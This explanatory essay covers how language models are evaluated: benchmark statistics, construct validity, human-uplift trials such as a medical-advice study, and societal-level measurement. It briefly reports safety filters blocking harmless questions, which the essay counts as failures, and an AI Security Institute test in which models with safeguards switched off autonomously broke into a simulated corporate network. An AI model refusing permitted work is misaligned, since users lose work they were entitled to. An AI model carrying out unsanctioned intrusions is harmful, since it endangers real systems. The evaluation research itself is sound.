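# Why large language models need evaluation at both the task level and the societal level

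## Task-level and societal-level evaluation: definitions and origins

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers evaluate them at two levels. A task-level evaluation measures a model's outputs on defined tasks under test conditions, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. A societal-level evaluation measures or estimates how a model's use affects groups, institutions, markets or public life, such as whether employers hire fewer junior writers or readers come to trust newspapers less. Most published evaluations are task-level. They are cheaper and faster, and a developer can run them before anyone outside the company has used the model. But a score on a set of tasks does not show what will happen once millions of people rely on the model, which is often what governments, employers and schools most want to know.

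### What a model is, and what counts as an evaluation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of those step-by-step estimates:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program produces text by picking a likely next token, appending it and repeating. The model is called "large" because it contains a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training it on enormous amounts of text. Most developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Earlier language software usually did one job, such as translation, but a large language model will attempt almost any job that someone can put into words, so no single test covers it. Testing is also difficult because the choice of the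 next token normally involves chance, so the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

An evaluation is a planned measurement of what an AI system does or of the effects it has. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, break a typical one into steps. The evaluator chooses a target, such as a particular risk of harm, turns it into something observable, measures that, and then judges the result against some idea of what is good enough. (They also count looser work as evaluation, such as open-ended probing of a system or watching how people actually use it.)

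A simple example is TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose target is truthfulness. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, and that larger models often repeated common human misconceptions in their answers. The observable quantity is the share of truthful answers. More testing will not settle whether 90 percent would be good enough, because that depends on who wants to use the model and what for. There is also the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, which here means whether the 817 questions capture truthfulness.

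Much of the argument for two levels of evaluation depends on distinguishing capability from risk. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, while a risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*), as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

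Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers about medicines. In a hospital where a pharmacist checks each answer and catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, one wrong dose gets through per 100,000 answers. In an app that sends the answers directly to patients, one gets through per 1,000. A test of the model gives the same result in both cases. The severity of the harm also depends on whether patients ask about vitamin C or blood thinners. A better model can still cause more harm in total. If the next version makes half as many mistakes per answer but patients ask the app ten times as many questions, five times as many wrong doses reach them.

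### Where the two levels come from

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this wording in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote that as these models spread through research and daily life, evaluating them becomes critical "not only at the task level, but also at the society level", so that people can better understand the potential risks.

"A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models" gives four reasons for evaluating models. First, evaluation reveals their strengths and weaknesses. For example, the PromptBench benchmark showed that adversarial changes to the wording of a request can cause models to fail. Second, evaluation can guide the design of how people and models work together. Third, people use the models widely, including in finance and healthcare, so the models need to be shown to be safe and reliable. Fourth, as models grow and acquire new abilities,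 existing tests may no longer be adequate for measuring their abilities or risks. Strictly speaking, none of these is a reason to measure effects on society. The third comes closest, but a hospital could try to address it with a harder test of medical knowledge, which is still a task-level evaluation.

The rest of the survey also focuses on tasks. Chang and colleagues organise it around what to evaluate, where (on which datasets and benchmarks) and how, and they divide the "what" into kinds of task, such as language processing, medical applications and natural science. Even headings that sound social, such as ethics or social sciences, are categories of task for a model to perform. A typical finding is that GLM-130B reached 85.8 percent accuracy on miscellaneous text classification. The survey therefore named the societal level but did little to develop it. ChatGPT was less than a year old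 at the time, and there was little evidence to collect about its effects on society.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) made a similar distinction that summer but included more at the societal level. It separated what can be evaluated in a "base system", one with no particular application yet, from what can be evaluated only among people and in society. The societal side has five categories: trust in the systems and people's ability to decide for themselves; inequality and violence against marginalized groups; who gains power; effects on jobs and creative work; and damage to the natural environment.

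### Three layers, and one harm followed through them

The most useful version of the distinction adds a level between the task and societal levels. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from safety engineering. Engineers in some hazardous industries used to test each component separately and judge the whole system by the combined results. This method fails when people and software interact freely, because harm can occur even when every component works as intended. The team therefore sorted evaluations by what the evaluator examines.

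- **Capability:** the AI system and its technical parts, meaning mainly its outputs but also its training data and filters.
- **Human interaction:** the people who use the system or see its outputs, and how well person and system perform together.
- **Systemic impact:** the larger systems that the AI becomes part of, such as an economy, a school system, a hospital or the natural environment.

Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, an evaluator can check how often a model's statements are false by comparing them with Wikipedia or running TruthfulQA. A low rate of false statements is desirable, but it doesn't measure how many people are misled. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody, while a calm, confident false statement about where to vote might fool many people.

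To find out whether people believe a model's output, evaluators have to recruit human participants. At the human interaction layer, Weidinger and colleagues point to experiments in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. They also discuss labelling synthetic or false content as a remedy. Earlier research found that such labels can make unlabelled items seem more accurate than before, an "implied truth effect" that evaluators could not discover by inspecting a model's outputs alone.

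Evaluation at the systemic layer measures different quantities, such as how far the public trusts the media or how much AI-generated falsehood is in circulation. These depend on how people share information and whether their country has fact-checking institutions. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dropped. The drop required the image, outlets that did not check it, and traders who believed the outlets. To measure effects like this, researchers can track trust through representative surveys or estimate what share of the news people see is false, as an earlier US study did across phones, computers and television. Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers can anticipate societal harms before deployment but can measure them only afterwards, because the effects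 depend on people using the system over time.

Task-level evaluation corresponds roughly to the capability layer, and societal-level evaluation to the systemic impact layer. The match is imperfect because the capability layer includes inspecting training data and measuring energy use, which don't test performance on a task, and because task-level evaluation covers ordinary usefulness as well as safety. The human interaction layer connects the two levels, because a model's outputs mostly affect society through what people do with them. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a job with and without the model, belong to this middle layer. Some effects on society don't depend on how people use the outputs. For example, the amount of local water a data centre takes for cooling depends on how much people use the models, and hardly at all on what they do with the answers.

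The framework describes the boundaries between its layers as gradual. When testers try to make a system misbehave, the number of failures is a capability result, but the effort required is evidence about human interaction, since it indicates how hard it would be for a malicious user to do the same. The layers can be studied in any order, or by different teams at the same time.

The term "systemic risk" can be misleading because sources define it differently. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systemic risks arise from the ways AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, rather than directly from what the models can do. The EU's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission page, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. "High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded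 in the most advanced models. The EU definition also mentions effects on public health, security and society as a whole, but a model enters the category through its capabilities, which task-level evaluations measure.

### How many evaluations looked beyond the model

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, citing a 2024 paper by Rauh and colleagues, that by December 2023 less than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered human–AI interaction and less than 10 percent considered broader contextual factors. These figures imply that more than 84 percent considered neither.

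Some imbalance is to be expected. A count like this gives a list of 500 prompts the same weight as a year of observation in hospitals, and the list takes far less time to make. Many of the systems were also too new for slow effects to show. Still, these reasons seem unlikely to fully explain a ratio this lopsided. Developers were also adding to the imbalance, since the evaluations they published with their large model releases were primarily capability evaluations, according to the 2023 review.

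There seems to be no newer count by layer. The closest is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources. It scored the reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labor of data labelers and content moderators. Scores ranged from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluators' averaged 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, since the team searched for outside studies by topic and so found ones that had evaluated something, but counted developers' reports even when they didn't address a topic.

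Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and only about 8 percent of their release reports covered data and moderation labor. One interviewee on the developers' side told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The study's seven topics all concern what an evaluator can assess in a model without knowing how anyone will use it. The study expressly leaves out evaluation at the level of people and society, so it cannot update the 2023 percentages.

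Other recent work suggests that the imbalance persists but does not quantify it. A review of earlier surveys in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that most safety evaluations still examined single responses to prompts written by researchers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law, finds that strong benchmark results did not carry over into practical usefulness, and criticizes existing evaluations for mainly describing model outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence "particularly sparse" on risks that arise when AI interacts with financial, educational or healthcare systems. The share of evaluations that look beyond the model may well have risen since 2023, but no one appears to have measured it.

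### Social topics and stated values

A benchmark about a social topic is still a task-level evaluation. In one study in the survey by Chang and colleagues, ChatGPT rated the credibility of news outlets, and its ratings correlated moderately with those of human experts. This result describes the model's outputs. A societal-level evaluation would have to find out whether people who consult ChatGPT about the news end up trusting different outlets. Similarly, Reuel and colleagues treat bias measured in a model's outputs as a fact about the base system, and say that connecting it to systemic discrimination takes a separate, societal evaluation.

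Even careful surveys blur these levels. Ziems and colleagues divide evaluation into model, human and societal levels, but these do not fully match the three layers. Their human level consists largely of tests of model outputs on human concerns such as values, fairness and safety. One of these tests, SafetyBench, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. Their societal section includes a field experiment in which some tutors worked with an AI assistant and others without one. It also includes a finding that specialised methods often beat ChatGPT at analysing mental health, which is a comparison of task scores.

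Tests of a model's stated values cause a similar confusion. Researchers use surveys made for people, such as the World Values Survey, or test which political views a model's answers represent. Solaiman and colleagues rightly classify this work as evaluation of the base system. If a model answers 70 percent of the items on a political questionnaire the way left-leaning respondents do, that result describes its outputs under one way of asking. The model might have no influence on voters because few of them ask it about politics. Another model might answer every item neutrally and still shift opinion through what it omits when it summarises the news. To measure a model's effect on opinion, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who do not.

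Labour-market forecasts are harder to classify as task-level or societal-level. Eloundou and colleagues, whose study Ziems and colleagues discuss, estimated how exposed US jobs are to language models and found that higher-income jobs may face more exposure. Such forecasts compare what models can do with the tasks that make up each job, without observing workers using the models. Weidinger and colleagues still place them at the systemic layer because they estimate a property of the job market. They also warn that "exposed" is ambiguous, because an exposed worker may become more productive or lose the job, and the forecast cannot distinguish the two without further assumptions or later data. These forecasts are therefore societal-level evaluations that rely on task-level inputs until employment and wage data are available.

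## What a task-level score measures

A task-level score is usually reported as a single percentage, but it depends on many choices. For GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths problems, people wrote the questions, which evaluators call items. An evaluator puts each item into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to reply with a number only, and sends it to the model. The model's answer also depends on chance and on settings that the evaluator picks, such as how long the model may reason before replying. A scoring rule then marks the answer right or wrong. GSM8K uses exact match, which means the answer must equal the one in the key. The score is the average of the marks.

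Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 84 percent right when it could reason at length and 55 percent when it answered without reasoning.

The scoring rule made a smaller difference. One model marked the answers, and a second model rechecked those marked wrong and flagged about 3 percent of them as possibly right. Safety filters also blocked 1.6 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's answers, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures because the questions were harmless. That seems right for someone choosing a product, but someone who wants to know what the model can work out might prefer to exclude the blocked answers.

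### How uncertain a score is

Suppose the evaluator has settled all of this and the model gets 80 percent on 500 items. Those items stand in for a much larger pool of questions that the benchmark's makers could have used, and a different 500 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such set to another:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

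Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. The formula treats each mark as a 1 or a 0. A mark that is 1 with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent marks divides that variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result. For a score of 80 percent on 500 items, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.5 points, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

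If a second model scored 83 percent on a separate set of 500 items, the uncertainty on the difference would be nearly 5 points, so the 3-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same items helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Adding items also helps, but reducing the uncertainty on the first model's score from 3.5 points to 1 would take about 6,100 items.

Repeating the same questions reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding new ones. Kelly and colleagues asked each model 544 questions six times each, for 3,264 answers per model. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 percent right. Treating every answer as a separate item would give an uncertainty of about half a percentage point. But six tries at one question mostly show how the model does on that question, and many of the questions were variants of each other. The team therefore estimated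 the uncertainty by recalculating the score many times over random draws of whole groups of related questions, which gave 1.5 points.

The simple formula also fails for scores at the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on the benchmark ExploitBench. This is an example of saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates the best models. With p = 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the model could never fail a question of that kind. Kelly and colleagues used a better formula for this case, which gives a lower limit of 97.3 percent when a model succeeds on all 136 groups of questions.

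These calculations cover only the chance involved in which items ended up in the test, not errors that affect every item in the same direction. If a model saw the questions and answers during training, adding a thousand more leaked questions would only make the evaluator more confident in a wrong score.

### Being right once and being right every time

If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. This may not matter to someone who asks it a single question, but a company that uses it to read ten invoices an hour will see at least one mistake in about one hour out of four.

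The independence assumption matters a lot here. A model that always fails the same 3 percent of questions and always gets the others right also scores 97 percent, but if someone picks a question at random and asks it ten times, the model has a 97 percent chance of being right all ten times. An average over single tries can't distinguish this model from one whose errors are independent from try to try.

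Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure this difference. It has 136 families of four questions, made up of one simple task and three variations on it. In one task, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The model tries each question six times, and the team used those tries to estimate the chance of getting four out of four right. If a model got five of the six right, its single-try score on that question is 83 percent. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong one, so its four-out-of-four score is 33 percent. A family's consistency score is the product of the four-out-of-four scores for its four questions, which estimates the chance that all 16 answers are right.

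| Model | Right on a single try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models on single tries become large under this stricter requirement. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers must be right.

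The top models still did much better than independent errors would predict, because their failures cluster on particular questions. If errors were independent, a model with a 97 percent chance on every try would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The second kind is harder to catch before release, because a tester who tries such a question once may well see a correct answer and move on.

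The 86 percent doesn't estimate how often these models fail at everyday jobs, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had failed. It therefore concentrates on known weak spots, especially in vision (73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception). Human testers, who worked without calculators or other tools, got 91 percent of the original questions right, which is below the top models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 out of 16.

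### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A precise and consistent score can still be a score for the wrong thing. This is the problem of construct validity, and the largest study of it in language-model benchmarks is by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for new benchmarks, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that remained. The main counts were:

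- 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8 percent of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language.
- 12.3 percent took their items entirely from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0 percent did so in part.
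- 81.3 percent relied at least partly on exact matching to mark answers.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The exact percentages call for some caution because two reviewers read the same article in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. A benchmark may still be good even if its makers never argued for its validity. The figure for statistics is the hardest to excuse, since calculating a standard error takes one line of arithmetic.

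Bean and colleagues go through GSM8K point by point. Its makers described it as a set of grade-school problems useful for probing the informal reasoning of language models. They wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and reported results over several runs, which is better than usual. They also said that the difficulty comes from a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the score doesn't separate the two, so a model that misreads a question loses the same mark as one that reasons badly.

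The problems also test a third skill, arithmetic. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so two teams can get different scores from the same model depending on whether they supply one. The benchmark also had no secret set of questions. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because the original problems were in the models' training data. Bean and colleagues still call GSM8K "generally valid" for grade-school maths, but a high score does not establish that a model is good at logical reasoning in general.

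Another way to check a benchmark is to compare its results with those of other benchmarks. Two tests of the same quality should rank models similarly, and tests of different qualities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same ability.

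Desai and colleagues' most worrying case is BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups that developers use to test for bias. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, probably because a model with better reading comprehension gets more of the questions right, whatever its biases. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. A company could therefore improve its published bias result by making the model better at reasoning.

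The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this method. Two bias tests may disagree because "bias" covers several different things and each test correctly measures a different one. Weak agreement is a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, but it doesn't prove the benchmark invalid.

### The critics and a defence

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general "language understanding", however good its items are, because any benchmark is a finite set of particular items from a particular context. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The researchers don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to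 the claims people base on them.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarking. Some of these problems are technical, such as poor documentation and test data that leaks into training. Others come from competition, which rewards record scores, often at the expense of broader societal concerns, and encourages developers to game the results. The review also criticises the habit of testing a model once, in isolation, even though people and other software will interact with it.

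Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts nearly all of these criticisms. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the standard complaints and writes, "All of this is true." He argues that benchmarks have nevertheless driven progress for decades, and that this success needs an explanation.

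His explanation is that rankings carry over from one test to another even when scores don't. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to its accuracy on other sets of images, even similar ones, but models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on those sets too. Researchers later built a dataset called ImageNot, designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. On this view, a benchmark is good for finding out which of two methods is better, but not how good either one is.

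Hardt is less confident that this holds for language models. One problem is that they train on huge amounts of internet text, which prepares some models for a given test far more than others. He proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this. Two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, initially ranked the same models quite differently, but the rankings agreed much better after all the models had comparable preparation. This helps researchers who want to compare training methods. It is less useful to a buyer, who gets the model with whatever preparation it had at release.

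A second problem arises when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, because the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose the leaderboard adds up each model's places and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, so A wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task, its total rises to 6, and B wins with 5, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way.

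The last problem is that models are becoming better than the people who mark them. Models can mark each other, but they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Hardt discusses the same crisis in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

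Hardt defends rankings, while the critics mostly attack what people infer from scores, so they disagree less than it first appears. I think the critics' point matters more for anyone interested in effects on society, and Hardt's own evidence strengthens it. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong doses will reach patients needs an error rate, but error rates don't carry over from one dataset to the next. Knowing that one model makes fewer errors than another helps the hospital choose between them, but doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

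### What task-level tests do well

Task-level tests are still needed. A developer can run them before release, when a model is still easy to fix or withhold, and other teams can repeat them with the same items and settings. Evaluators can also change one condition at a time and see what happens. When Kelly and colleagues cut the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon could do, its consistency score fell by 42 points on maths and symbol problems but only 3 points on vision. That is fairly strong evidence that more reasoning won't fix the vision errors. Such a controlled comparison is rarely possible once a product is in use, because the users, their questions and the software around the model all change at once.

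These strengths make task-level tests useful for early warning. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of whether models can break into a simulated company computer network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains that the network's builders had the design reviewed for security and planted no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed an attack on even the institute's small, weakly defended network until that April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about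 $50 of computing.

This is a serious warning about capability, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated it as one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the centre's advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But several conditions keep the result from being a forecast of harm:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are on in the public versions.
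- No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the attack.
- A mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.
- All 12 attempts were on the same simulated network.

Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of capability, because it shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. But it also means the test doesn't measure how often they fail. The lack of defenders could matter a great deal, since an intruder who sets off an alarm in a real company may lose access.

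The fourth condition reverses the invoice problem, because all twelve attempts had the same target. Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model has a high success rate on Zero Energy. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do this only about one time in twenty, so the real rate is probably higher. But Zero Energy is only one network, so the result is a sample of one for estimating how many company networks the model could break into. Another evaluator's results suggest that the target matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

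An estimate of risk would also need figures on how many people will try such attacks, how well defended their targets are, how much damage a break-in does, and how many of the attacks would have succeeded without the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. A model may be less useful than its scores suggest. In one trial of medical advice, models did far better alone than members of the public did with their help. A model may also be more capable than its scores suggest if evaluators stop testing too early. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its networks in April, it limited the model to processing 100 million tokens of text per attempt. The model was still improving at that limit,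 and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

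## What people achieve when they use the model

A direct way to find out whether a model helps people is to give it to some of them, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Evaluators call the difference uplift:

uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

The second average is an estimate of the counterfactual, which here means what the first group would have achieved without the model and can't be observed directly. The estimate is sound only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If people decide for themselves whether to use the model, those who choose it may be younger, more patient or better at the job, and the effects of these differences will be mistaken for effects of the model. Researchers avoid this by assigning people at random, so that age and skill don't influence who gets the model. Both groups then do the same job, and the researchers score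 them by the same rule. The result can be a diagnosis, the hours a job takes or, in persuasion experiments, a change of opinion.

The size of the uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. A chatbot might help a lot compared with a textbook but not at all compared with a search engine. The uplift also depends on when researchers measure it, because a student may do better while the model is available and worse once it is removed.

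These trials need many people. When about half of each group succeeds, the margin of error on the uplift at 95 percent confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5 / n), where n is the number of people per group. Reducing it to 5 percentage points takes about 770 people per group, or 1,540 in total. Recruiting that many people can take weeks, while a model can answer 1,540 test questions in an afternoon.

### A trial of medical advice

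*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared a task score with uplift on the same medical cases. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the trial in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the medical conditions that might explain each case.

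The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups chatted with a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each scenario, participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Each person handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

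When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95 percent interval 1.45 to 2.13). If 34 percent of the model users succeeded, for example, about 48 percent of the control group would have succeeded, an uplift of minus 14 points.

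The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People chose correctly about 43 percent of the time, with no significant difference between model users and the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see where the right answers got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | User named one in the final answer |
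|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o scored 29 points lower when talking to a person than when working alone, and the person's answer scored at least another 31 points lower.

The first loss came partly from users leaving out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models' answers were also inconsistent. In a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

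The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Users wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Some of this loss comes from the scoring rule, which counted a list as correct if anything on it was relevant and so favoured the longer lists in the conversations. But the same rule applied to the control group's answers, so it doesn't explain why users with a model did worse than the control group.

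The models' ranking also changed when people used them. Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then named the fewest relevant conditions on average. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because there were only three models and their margins of error in the conversations overlapped. The results still don't support the idea that rankings carry over from tests to use by people, although Moritz Hardt found that they carried over from one image dataset to another.

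### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues tried two simpler tests that a developer might hope would predict such results. They first gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, choosing ones that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenario itself. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer couldn't estimate users' scores by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's exam score.

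The second test replaced the human participants with simulated ones. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right care 57.3 percent of the time, both well above the human results.

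The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients also didn't reliably match those that were hard for people. If simulated patients' scores had risen and fallen point for point with people's scores, a line fitted through them would have had a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions, with wide uncertainty. A simulated patient presumably describes its symptoms more fully than someone typing on a phone, although the trial didn't isolate the reason for the mismatch.

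The human trial was artificial too. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out someone else's symptoms, and the scenarios covered common conditions. Real patients know more about how they feel and have more reason to read carefully, but they may be frightened or in pain, so it's hard to say which way testing real patients would shift the result.

### Whether newer models would do better

Participants took part between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using those models would do better.

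More medical knowledge alone would not help much. GPT-4o already scored 94.7 percent when it worked alone, so a perfect model would gain only about 5 points, while at least 60 points were lost when people used the model. A newer model would have to handle the conversation better by asking for missing facts and making its main recommendation hard to overlook. Newer models may well be better at this.

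*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) argues that medical evaluations usually start after someone has stated the problem clearly, while real patients often start with a vague or misleading complaint. The paper calls the distance between these starting points the "preformulation gap". In July 2026, the researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases. In one, the patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

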